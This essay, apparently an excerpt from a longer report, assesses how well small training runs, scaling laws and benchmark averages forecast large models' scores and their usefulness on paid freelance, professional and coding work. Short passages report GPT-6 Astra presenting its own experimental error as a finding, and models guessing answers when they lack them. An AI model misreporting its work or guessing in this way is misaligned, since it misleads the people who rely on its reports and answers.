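If 25 models score between 30 and 36 with a mean of 33, the signal is 0.18. If one model's score varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 points near the end of training, the noise is about 0.015, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 12. Measuring this noise requires no extra training, and the measurement closely tracked the variation between full runs repeated with different seeds.

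The ratio of the spread in scores between models to the variation in scores during training predicted decision accuracy with an R² of 0.626 across the OLMES tasks, while neither quantity predicted it alone. Both matter because a test is useless if every model scores the same on it or if scores change too much from one day of training to the next.

The table shows the ratio, and the decision accuracy when models with 150 million parameters predict the ranking of models with 1 billion. "Likelihood" means the researchers scored the probability the model assigned to the correct answer's text, instead of grading the answer the model gave.

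| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, likelihood | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93% | 93% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89% | 92% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55% | 80% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
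| GSM8K (word problems) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| Average of 30 tasks | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77% | 84% |

The last column overstates the gains. Heineman and colleagues use the same measure for the small and the large models in their formula, so the column shows how well the small models' likelihood predicts the large models' likelihood. That probably explains why they report a large gain on mathematics, while Magnusson and colleagues, who kept accuracy as the target, found none.

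The 30-task average, in the last row, ranked corpora less reliably than ARC Easy or MMLU alone. Averaging is meant to cancel noise, but it also adds noise when it includes tasks on which small models are guessing. Leaving tasks out can therefore help. A subset of 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects had a better ratio than the full test and raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low ratio may also indicate badly made questions, since 10 of the 20 MMLU subjects with the most labelling errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce an overlap of about seven.

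A test with a high ratio, such as ARC Easy, reliably ranks corpora by their effect on that test's scores, but the ratio doesn't show that the test measures anything worthwhile.

### From computing power to loss to score

Developers who need the score itself, and not just the winner, usually forecast it in two steps. They start from the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text: it is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. Loss falls smoothly as models grow, even while their test scores stay at chance. For the two-step forecast, the loss on the correct answers to the task works the same way. The developer fits one curve from computing power C to loss L, and another from loss to accuracy:

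L = A/C^α + E

accuracy = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Here E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power, b is roughly the score from guessing, and the other letters are constants fitted to small models. Since accuracy rises as loss falls, k is negative.

When the second curve is steep, a small error in the loss becomes a large error in the score. With a = 0.75, b = 0.25, k = −10 and L₀ = 0.9, a loss of 1.00 gives an accuracy of 45% and a loss of 0.95 gives 53%, so a 5% error in the loss changes the accuracy by 8 points.

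Magnusson and colleagues tested eight versions of this forecast, including some that predict accuracy directly from computing power. The standard two-step version missed the large models' accuracy by 3.1 points on average, the best version by 2.6 and the worst by 65. None of the eight was better for choosing corpora than ranking them at one model size with the same computing budget. An error of 3 points is enough to reverse the order of two corpora that are 2 points apart. In principle, curve fitting should have an advantage, because only curve fitting can predict that one corpus will overtake another as models grow. In these experiments, overtaking seems to have mattered less than the errors that curve fitting introduced, though the researchers found it hard to tell real overtaking from noise.

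*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that forecasting accuracy directly from computing power worked better on larger models than forecasting it in two steps, although the two-step curves had fitted the smaller models better. It attributes this to errors compounding from one step to the next. In DataDecide, the direct versions did far worse than the standard two-step one, with errors of 17 and 42 points. The scale of the experiments may explain the different results, because a direct fit needs models whose accuracy has already begun to rise. DataDecide's largest models took about 7 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations to train, while the other paper's fits included models that took up to 6 × 10²¹.

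The two-step method has a similar problem. If every small model scores zero, the data don't show where the second curve starts to rise. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tested this case, and the method predicted a nearly flat line at zero, missing by 16 to 24 points. Scores from stronger models that others have trained can be used to position the curve, but a company building the most capable model yet has no stronger models to use.

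### How many tasks scale predictably

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how often the link between loss and score is regular enough to extrapolate. They used 46 tasks from an earlier, more optimistic study by Samir Gadre and colleagues, who had focused on predicting averages because individual tasks were too erratic. Scores improved smoothly along the expected curve on 18 of the 46 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

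The 39% describes one set of models and tasks, and it shouldn't be read as the chance that a new task will be predictable. It also depends on a strict definition, which counts a task as irregular if scores stay at chance and then climb quickly. A forecaster with a few models on the climb could still make some use of their scores in a forecast.

The pattern for a single task can also change with details of the experiment. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell with scale in Gadre's experiments but followed a clean curve in DataDecide's, where the questions had more answer options. BoolQ showed no trend in DataDecide's data but a clearer one in Gadre's, which covered a wider range of loss. The text used to measure loss also matters. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on the RedPajama corpus seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when the researchers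 measured loss on web text. The order seemed to reverse when they measured it on computer code. A developer who reads about a reliable curve for a task still has to check that it holds in their own experiments.

### Badly tuned small models

Part of the unreliability comes from how people train the small models. To keep a comparison fair, researchers usually train on every corpus with the same settings. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of settings can determine which corpus scores better. They compared the DCLM corpus with a version with more duplicates removed. At one learning rate (the size of the adjustment a network makes at each training step), DCLM was better on both loss and the average of five benchmarks. At a slightly higher rate, the version with fewer duplicates was better on both.

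The developer of a large model will tune its settings to whichever corpus wins, so the comparison that matters is between corpora at their best settings. Wang and colleagues propose a shortcut, which is to train the small models with a tiny learning rate. For a single step of size η, the change in loss on the test text is approximately

−η(g_test · g_train) + (η²/2)(g_train · H g_train),

where the gradients g_test and g_train are the directions in which the network would have to change to predict the test text and the training text better, and H describes how the test loss curves. When η is tiny, the second term is negligible. What remains is how far learning from the corpus also helps with the test text, which depends on the corpus rather than on the settings. At larger values of η the second term can outweigh the first and reverse the ranking.

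They tried this on 23 corpora, with a small model of 125 million parameters and a carefully tuned target model of 1 billion. At a learning rate thirty times lower than usual, the rank correlation between the small and large models rose above 0.95. But they ranked the corpora by loss on a general text collection, so the result doesn't show that the top-ranked corpus would produce better scores on any particular task.

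DataDecide set the learning rate by a formula based on model size, so its 80% figure describes how well small runs predict large runs under that formula. The large models might rank differently if each were trained with the best settings for its corpus.

Two of the three researchers who reported the 39% result later returned to the problem with colleagues at Meta and reached a more hopeful conclusion. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) argues that loss follows regular curves in models as small as 4 million parameters, and that researchers miss these curves because they don't tune enough. No curve was visible with 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, but one emerged with 64 and was accurate with 256. Small models are more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best result, compared with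 28.1% at 134 million. The extensive search is practical because the models that need it most take so little compute to train. If the training text grows in proportion to the model, one run at 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million.

This makes the curve fitted to small runs usable for forecasting loss, but it does not make loss a reliable predictor of task scores. Lourie and colleagues avoid having to predict task scores by relying on an earlier finding that models trained on the same text and with the same loss have the same abilities, whatever their design. A design that reaches a given loss with less compute is then better for every task, including tasks that nobody can forecast. The argument fails when the training text changes, because two models with equal loss may then be good at different things. Lourie and colleagues say their method can help a developer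 choose a network design but not a corpus.

They also warn against extending the curves too far. Their curves held over about a tenfold increase in model size. Beyond that, curves fitted to separate batches of runs diverged, because each batch gave a different estimate of E, the loss that no amount of computing power removes. Their case study compared two positions for the normalisation layer, a standard component of these models. The curves predicted that the older design would eventually do better if each design had its own E, but that the newer one would stay ahead if both shared the same E. They chose the newer design, partly because it was easier to tune. Researchers had already reached the same answer years before, so the case study shows how to use the method but doesn't really test whether it can predict a result that isn't yet known.

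### Reading an expert's solution

A model that can't solve a problem may still recognise a good solution. Several groups have used this to get information from models that score zero.

In Koh and colleagues' method, rBridge, a leading model writes out its reasoning on each benchmark question, and the researchers measure the small model's loss on each token of that reasoning. They give more weight to tokens to which the leading model assigned high probability, on the theory that these carry the reasoning while the rest are formatting or style. On DataDecide's 25 corpora, rBridge reached a decision accuracy of 80.8% on the average of two OLMES tasks, using models of under 100 million parameters. The best of the simpler measures needed at least 100 times as much computing power to match it.

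The rBridge paper also uses a 1-billion-parameter model to predict a 13-billion-parameter model's performance on six reasoning and programming benchmarks. The average R² was 0.87 with rBridge and 0.30 with the small model's test scores. The data points were successive stages in the training of the two models, so a shared upward trend inflates the fit, but the small model's rBridge score does at least improve steadily during training, which its test scores don't.

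Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, take the idea further. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect a written solution to each question in the benchmark, from a person or a strong model. Wrong solutions stay in, since real experts make mistakes too.
2. Give the question and the solution to the candidate model, which only reads. At each of the last 1,000 tokens of the solution, record the probabilities it gave to every possible next token.
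3. Compute ten statistics for each token. Examples are the loss, whether the expert's token was the model's first choice or among its top five, where it ranked, and how undecided the model was (its entropy).
4. Average each statistic over the solution in eight ways, for instance equally, with more weight on rare tokens, or with more weight where the model was undecided.

Ten statistics and eight weightings make 80 measures, all from a single reading. The weighting can greatly change the result. Suppose a model's first choice matches the expert's on two common words but misses the rare word that names the key step. With equal weights, the model agrees with the expert 67% of the time. If the common words each have a weight of 0.1 and the rare word has a weight of 0.9, the agreement is 0.2/1.1, or 18%.

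Patel and colleagues first used the measures to rank 18 finished models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters on six hard benchmarks of mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. They set aside two benchmarks at a time and used the other four, with a random 60% of the models, to learn how to combine the measures. Then they used that combination to rank all 18 models on the two benchmarks they had set aside.

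| Predictor | Mean rank correlation on the benchmarks set aside |
|---|---|
| rBridge | 0.33 |
| Loss on general web text | 0.36 |
| Best single measure | 0.54 |
| Three measures combined | 0.78 |
| All 80 measures combined | 0.81 |

The comparison somewhat favors the new method, which was fitted using scores on four benchmarks. Loss on web text was not fitted to any scores, and rBridge was designed for corpora and training runs, not for ranking finished models from different developers. A stronger baseline would have been the models' plain average on the four known benchmarks, since such averages predict left-out benchmarks well. The measures do have an advantage over an average when a model has no scores yet or the new benchmark is too expensive to run.

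Patel and colleagues returned to DataDecide to test measures for choosing training text. Their best measure was the share of tokens for which the expert's choice was among the model's top five, with more weight on common tokens. It ranked over 85% of corpus pairs correctly using models that took about a hundred-thousandth of the target's computing power. Benchmark accuracy needed more than a tenth of the target's computing power to do as well, so the reported saving is 10,000-fold. But accuracy is the weakest alternative at such small sizes, and simpler probability measures had already achieved part of the saving. The researchers also picked the best of 80 measures after seeing all the results. A developer who had to choose one in advance would probably get a somewhat worse result.

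Their last experiment forecast one model's scores late in training from its early stages. They fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and tested them at step 1.4 million, about 18 times further on. The typical error over the ten OLMES tasks was 2.4 points with their measures, 5.9 with loss and 5.5 with the amount of training alone. Their measures were the most accurate on only five of the ten tasks, but did better on average because their largest error was 6.9 points, while each of the other methods missed by about 13 points on at least one task. The experiment used only one model, so it is unclear how often the method would do as well on others.

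No one measure was best in all three experiments, so it is hard to know which to use for a new purpose. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) learn a measure from data. They train a small scoring component to weight each token in a set of 550 examples so that the weighted loss of many existing models lines up with their scores on a task. They learned the weights mostly from smaller models and tested them on larger ones. The typical error on MMLU was about 4 points, compared with 15 for unweighted loss, and on GSM8K it was 8 compared with 27. On HellaSwag, unweighted loss did slightly better. The method needs dozens of models with known scores on the task, so it suits established benchmarks better than new ones.

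### When small runs have been a good guide

In the successful experiments, the small models differed on the measure by more than chance could explain. A developer can check this with little compute by training a small model twice on the same corpus with different seeds. If the two runs differ as much as runs on different corpora do, the developer can't use the small models to rank the corpora and needs a more sensitive measure or a larger model.

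The training settings also have to suit each option being compared, or at least not favour one of them. For network designs, this means a long search for good settings at small sizes. For corpora, a very low learning rate is a promising substitute for that search, but so far the evidence for it concerns loss more than task scores.

Small runs have been better at predicting which large model will score higher than at predicting the scores themselves, and the jumps in scale have been small. DataDecide's step from 150 million to 1 billion parameters multiplies the computing power by about 50. The largest model that any of these studies predicted from a smaller one had 32 billion parameters, and most of the target models had been trained only to predict text. Commercial models are then trained at length to follow instructions and solve problems. Koh and colleagues included a short version of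 this training for their 13-billion-parameter model, and the fit was nearly as good (R² of 0.85), but one brief round is a mild test of whether an early advantage survives the longer training.

These limits matter less if a developer uses small runs to eliminate bad options. Koh and colleagues suggest training very small models to discard most candidates, then medium-sized models on the rest. A developer with 25 corpora could train a model of 100 million parameters on each, a model of 1 billion on each of the best five, and a final model of 32 billion on the best of those. If compute rises in proportion to model size, the whole procedure would use about 1.2 times as much as the final run alone, whereas training the final model on every corpus would use 25 times as much. The first round can misrank close candidates without eliminating the best corpus, as long as that corpus finishes in the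 top five. Koh and colleagues have tested the separate stages but not yet the whole procedure.

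## Benchmark averages and performance on paid work

All the forecasts so far have been of benchmark scores, but an employer wants to know whether a model's floor plan, spreadsheet or patch will be good enough to use. Predicting that is the hardest test of the third premise, that whatever raises the average also determines performance on the untested task, because no benchmark in the suite measures the outcome.

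### What counts as an outside check

Psychologists call the outcome that a test should predict its criterion. For a university entrance exam, the criterion might be students' grades two years later. A criterion tests a benchmark average fairly only under three conditions:

- **Independent choice.** Nobody should pick the criterion because it resembles the suite. Tasks that are easy to set up and mark tend to be alike, so an average of such tasks will look good at predicting one more of them.
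- **A judge who needs the work.** A client who has to print the logo will notice faults that a marking script misses.
- **No overlap with the average.** An average partly predicts any test that it contains.

Overlap between a benchmark average and the test it is supposed to predict is easy to miss. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first on GDPval-AA, its test of professional tasks. This ranking was not evidence that the company's Intelligence Index predicts professional work, because the Index included GDPval-AA. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* still lists GDPval-AA among the nine components of version 4.1.1 of the Index, and the company removed it only in October with version 5.

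### The Remote Labor Index

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark mostly from paid jobs that freelancers had already completed. They recruited 358 freelancers from Upwork, a marketplace for remote freelance work, and collected 550 projects, which they cut to 240 after several rounds of review. The projects include animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. Each comes with a written brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the largest cost over $10,000.

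Three evaluators each judge whether the model's work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does, and whether a reasonable client would accept it. A project passes by majority vote, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

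In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed six of the projects (2.5%), and GPT-5 completed four. The evaluators judged 46% of the deliverables to be of poor quality and 36% to be incomplete. Some videos were eight seconds long when the brief asked for eight minutes.

The evaluators only play the part of a client, so their judgments are weaker evidence than a real client's. Their 94.4% agreement rate is also weak evidence of reliability, because almost all the work failed, and two judges who each rejected 97% of it at random would agree 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the models' work gets more complex. The index also leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team, so a model that completed every project could still do those jobs badly.

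### GDPval

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used national statistics to choose the occupations in *GDPval*. They selected 44 mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages within the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. Other experts in the same occupation then ranked work by people and models without being told which was which, spending over an hour on each comparison.

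Experts compared models' work with a professional's on 220 GDPval tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with work rated as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI built GDPval and sells some of the models it tests, but its own models did not come first on the tasks it chose. Two human graders agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with the humans 66% of the time, so the ratings depend a good deal on the grader's taste.

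The two papers came out in the same month, but the best model in each matched professionals nearly half the time on GDPval and 2.5% of the time on the freelance projects. Both papers compare the model's work with a professional's, so the gap probably comes mostly from differences in the jobs. A GDPval task supplies all the context and asks for one finished product. Models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of that context. The freelance projects take longer and involve more video, audio and three-dimensional design, where a model has to look at its work to find mistakes. A benchmark average that predicted success rates well on one of these tests would have been far off on the other.

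### From 2.5% to 41.3%

Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the freelance projects, according to the comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. It ran at its "high" effort setting, while the other models in that comparison ran at their highest. The table below shows the results alongside the aggregate scores from the same autumn.

| Model | Remote Labor Index | Intelligence Index, version 5 | Epoch Capabilities Index |
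|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 62 or more | 174 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 59 | Level with GPT-6 Astra |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 57 | 166 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 55 or less | 164 |

The Intelligence Index scores come from Artificial Analysis (2026), which announced version 5 in October, and from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November. The latter ranks Fable 5.2 first and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra second, with a score five points higher than GPT-6 Astra's. Lee gives the scores of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 on Epoch's scale. In *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on that scale.

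Both aggregates put the models in the right order, but differences in the Intelligence Index are a poor guide to the size of the gaps in freelance work. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were two points apart on the index and half a percentage point apart on freelance work, while a lead of three points or slightly more on the index corresponded to a gap of twenty percentage points.

Epoch's scale does better, because its formula specifies how a score should rise with capability. GPT-5, with a capability of 150, completed 1.7% of the projects, and GPT-6 Astra, with 166, completed 20.8%. The S-curve through those two results predicts 16% for Fable 5.1 and 51% for Fable 5.2. They actually completed 17.9% and 41.3%, so the curve overestimated Fable 5.2 by about 10 percentage points.

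That forecast is shaky because GPT-5's figure rests on only four completed projects. With the other set of tools that Mazeika and colleagues tried, GPT-5 completed two, and starting from two, the curve predicts 59% for Fable 5.2. A straight line through the original points predicts 30%. In all of these forecasts the new model does much better than its predecessors, but the predicted share of work it would complete ranges from about a third to more than half.

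### How little three models can show

With 240 projects, a score near 20% has a standard error of about 2.6 points. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by roughly one project, which is too little to show which is better at this work. The only clear result among the three newest models is that Fable 5.2 beats the other two. An index that ranked the three at random would have a one-in-three chance of putting Fable 5.2 first.

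Anthropic's table has nine other benchmarks with scores for all four models. Three of them also rank the models in exactly the same order as the Remote Labor Index, even though they have little to do with freelance work. One tests coding, one tests office workflows, and one has models control simulated robots.

It is just as easy to find a case where the benchmark average fails to predict performance on paid work. In September, before version 5 of the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put GPT-6 Astra five points behind Fable 5.1 on the index, but it completed slightly more of the freelance projects. The difference was about seven projects, which could also be luck.

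The gap between two models also depends on how hard the work is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thinks Fable 5.2 is worth its price on difficult, complex or long tasks but is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes. Anthropic recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and knowledge work. On AA-Briefcase, the office-work test in the Intelligence Index, Opus 5.5 is slightly ahead, with an Elo rating of 1800 to Fable 5.2's 1785. This fits the S-curve, on which two strong models score almost the same on easy tasks and differ most on tasks near the limit of what they can do. A company with mostly routine work could therefore pay more for the model with the higher average and notice no difference.

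### Developers with and without AI

Even a benchmark of paid work tests the model working alone. Most people who use AI at work check its output, correct it and decide when to ignore it. A trial with real workers can measure whether using AI this way saves them time.

METR, which also measures time horizons, ran such a trial in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers to work on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had contributed to for about five years on average. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When allowed AI, most used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models at the time. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%).

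METR began a second trial later that year and described it in February 2026. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, though the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more. Another 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The true time savings were probably larger, because the sample of developers and tasks had become less representative. Some developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. AI probably helps most on those tasks. METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI than a year earlier, but that it could not tell from the data by how much, and began redesigning the experiment.

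The first trial gives good reason not to assume that a model with a high coding score will save developers time, and the developers' own impressions were no better a guide. But both trials compared AI with no AI, rather than one model with another, so they can't show whether the model with the higher average is also more helpful. Testing that would require a trial that assigns models at random, which developers who refuse to work without AI might still agree to join.

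### Code that passes the tests

Coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified count a problem as solved if the model's patch passes the project's automated tests. The maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, also care whether the code is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project. In August 2025, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from projects in its first trial. The model's patches passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but none was ready to merge.

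In a larger review from March 2026, four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects judged 296 patches by models from mid-2024 to late 2025. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how strict or inconsistent they were. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that had been merged into the projects. The models had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor would have received comments and tried again, so the review shows how much the test score overstates one-shot work, not what a model could do with feedback.

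If every model lost half its score in this way, the test would still rank them correctly. The ranking would be wrong only if some models wrote tidier patches than others. METR did see some sign that acceptance rates were rising more slowly than test scores.

Benchmark makers have since begun to grade code by whether a project's maintainer would merge it. FrontierCode 2.0, from the AI coding company Cognition, does this for 132 tasks in real open-source projects. An attempt scores zero if it fails any check that would block a merge. Opus 5.5 scored 46% in October. Artificial Analysis gives the benchmark a 15% weight in the Intelligence Index, which should make the index's average a better guide to whether a model can write usable code. But merging under these rules can no longer serve as an outside check on the average, because it is now part of it.

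### Asking the people who need the work

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Epoch had a real stake in the work and marked it by the standards it applies to employees. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the marking criteria on average, but Epoch would still have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

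Work that meets 65% of the criteria can be worth much less than 65% of the job. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A supervisor who missed the error would have been worse off than with no experiment.

The two leaders tied here and are close together on Epoch's index, so the index predicted their order reasonably well. It did not predict how good their work would be. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the two newer models that top the index, and neither met the employee standard. The eleven tasks come from one small research organisation that studies AI, so another employer might find the same models good enough, or much worse.

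### Models that guess

An employer also needs to know what a model does when it lacks the answer. The hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis reports for AA-Omniscience is the share of guesses among the questions that the model did not answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + declined questions).

Suppose two models each answer 500 of 1,000 questions correctly. On the remaining 500, one model has an error rate of 4%, so it gives 20 wrong answers and declines the other 480 questions. The second has an error rate of 59%, so it gives 295 wrong answers, which the user has to find among the 500 right ones.

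Those are the lowest and highest rates that Artificial Analysis reported for four leading models in autumn 2026.

| Model | Intelligence Index, version 5 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 4% |

Gemini 4 Carbon and Opus 5.5 are one point apart on the Index, but Opus 5.5 is more than four times as likely to guess when it lacks the answer. This hallucination rate makes up only 5% of the Index, so a difference of 39 percentage points changes the total by about two points, which a model can easily gain back on other parts of the Index. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* describes an earlier case, in which Opus 5 took first place on the Index while its hallucination rate rose to 50% because it answered more often when it was uncertain.

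The total hides differences in coding performance as well as in guessing. GPT-6.2 Astra gained five points on the Intelligence Index over its predecessor but nothing on the company's separate index for coding agents. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol gained two points on the Intelligence Index but lost three on the coding index, largely because it more often left key facts out of its answers about code.

### Weighting tests by occupation

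If different jobs need different capabilities, one remedy is to weight the tests to match the job. Artificial Analysis now publishes six job-specific indexes, for law, healthcare, finance, engineering, economics and business operations. Each weights a set of capabilities by how often they appear in that field's real tasks, based on a catalogue of work activities similar to O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. The legal index gives 30% to legal knowledge, 25% to office projects and 15% each to reasoning and to avoiding invented facts. The difference in guessing between Gemini 4 Carbon and Opus 5.5 amounts to two points on the general Index and about six on the legal one.

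This seems reasonable, but Artificial Analysis offers no evidence that the legal index predicts legal work better than the general one. The six indexes also use mostly the same benchmarks. When those benchmarks rank models similarly, changing their weights will change few rankings.

In *ORQA*, Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj (2026) tested 15 models on 480 questions they wrote about 116 occupations, using sources such as regulators and licensing bodies. They then weighted each occupation by its wage bill, the number of people in it multiplied by their average pay. Weighting raised the top three models' scores from 62.4%, 60.3% and 58.7% to 66.8%, 64.2% and 63.4%, but did not change their order.

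Scores on the questions agreed closely with GDPval, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over five models, which means the two rankings were the same except for two adjacent models swapped. The correlation with GDPval-AA was 0.92 over eleven models. This is stronger evidence, but almost any test would separate the leading models in that group from the much weaker ones. Krishnan and colleagues did not compare how well the weighted and unweighted scores predict performance, so the study doesn't show that weighting helps.

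The benchmark seems to show large gaps between occupations. GPT-5.4 got 60.3% right overall but nothing right for actuaries, sheet metal workers, or fish and game wardens. But there are only about four questions per occupation, and a model that is right 60% of the time would miss all four in 2.6% of occupations, or three out of 116, by chance. Results for broader occupational groups are more reliable. The leading models scored 78–80% on questions for healthcare practitioners and 36–43% on those for office and administrative staff, so a hospital that sees a model do well on clinical work might expect too much of it in billing.

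Giving the leading models a web search tool raised their multiple-choice scores to 78–80%. This gain is much larger than the four-point gap between first and third place, and an employer can add web search without switching models.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to choose a benchmark's fields by their share of GDP or from O*NET, because many tasks don't justify the price of a leading model. Their own benchmark of 206 tasks covers fields where they expect such models to matter most, including chip design, cybersecurity and biology, and omits government and real estate. This choice of fields suits an investor who follows the most advanced models better than it suits a town council. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on the benchmark despite being weak at software engineering, whereas Fable 5.2 leads the Intelligence Index.

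There is therefore little evidence that either new weights or the automatically generated occupation tests described earlier can predict performance in one occupation. A convincing study would have practitioners in one field judge the work of a few dozen models, then check whether the field's own index predicts their verdicts better than a plain average does. Until then, the indexes are most useful for making the weights explicit, so that a law firm can see which weights it is assuming and change them.

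### Telling generations apart

Defenders of averages can accept most of this but reply that it applies only to models with similar scores. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored five leading models between 61 and 66 on its Intelligence Index, while the median among comparable models was 36. No one should expect a five-point gap to show which model is better at paid work, but a 25-point gap might.

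Results on the Remote Labor Index support using benchmark averages to forecast performance on paid work. All six agents from October 2025 completed under 3% of the projects, and all four models from autumn 2026 completed more than 17%. The two groups are also far apart on Epoch's scale, with GPT-5 at 150 and the later models at 164 or above. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that performance on GDPval rose steadily across successive OpenAI models.

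Release dates would have separated those groups just as well, and they also account for much of the agreement among benchmarks. Fable 5.2 is better evidence for the averages because it came out within weeks of Opus 5.5 and about ten weeks after Fable 5.1. Its release date gave no reason to expect twice as much completed work, but its position on both indexes gave a reason to expect more. One model is a small sample, but cases like this test whether an average predicts anything that release dates don't.

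A large rise in benchmark averages gives an employer good reason to repeat an old trial of AI on its work. In February 2026 an Epoch researcher tried to hand his own tasks to AI, and it failed all of them. By October, Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, and Epoch had partly automated that step in its daily work.

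## How training for a suite changes what its average means

An AI company that knows which benchmarks make up an index can train its models to do well on them. The models' average will rise, but their performance on other work may not. The fourth premise is that averages still forecast other work when developers train models to do well on the suite. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general worry that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it to control something.

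Suppose four developers each gain five points on the same average. One had test questions in its training data, and another drilled its model on multiple-choice questions. The other two published the luckiest of twenty versions of a model and taught a model to write better code. A shipping company that wants a model to check customs declarations sees four equal averages, but it should not expect four equal results. Roughly speaking,

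score = general ability + the skill tested + practice at the format + remembered answers + luck.

Checking customs declarations requires general ability, and perhaps some of the skills and formats that the suite tests. Neither remembered answers nor good luck on the suite carries over to this work.

### Test questions in the training data

Developers train models on web text, and many benchmarks are public on the web, so test questions and answers can end up in the training data by accident. If a share c of a test's questions leaks this way and the model gets all of those right, a score of s becomes s + c(1 − s). With a tenth of the questions leaked, a model that would have scored 60% scores 64%. If this happens on one of ten benchmarks, the average rises by only 0.4 points, but leading models are often a point or two apart, and leaks on several tests add up.

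None of the gain from contamination carries over to other work, so a contaminated average is an unreliable forecast. Contamination also tends to favour newer models and exaggerate progress, because a model trained before a benchmark came out can't have had it in its training data. If every model gained equally, the scores would be too high but the ranking would still be right.

Developers can search their training data for test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test instances from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for shared wording, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Checking those pairs, about five million in all, is feasible. Comparing every document in a web-sized corpus with every test question by meaning is far harder, and a search for exact wording misses paraphrases. Even without copied questions,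 a developer who repeatedly tests versions of a model on the same questions and keeps the changes that help gradually fits the model to those questions, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes.

Some evidence suggests that contamination has little effect on rankings. Zhu cites his separate work on a price index built from benchmark scores, where removing the benchmarks flagged for contamination left the ranking of models almost unchanged (rank correlation 0.998). Removing them shifted the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6, so the choice of benchmarks affected the size of the trend much more than the order of the models.

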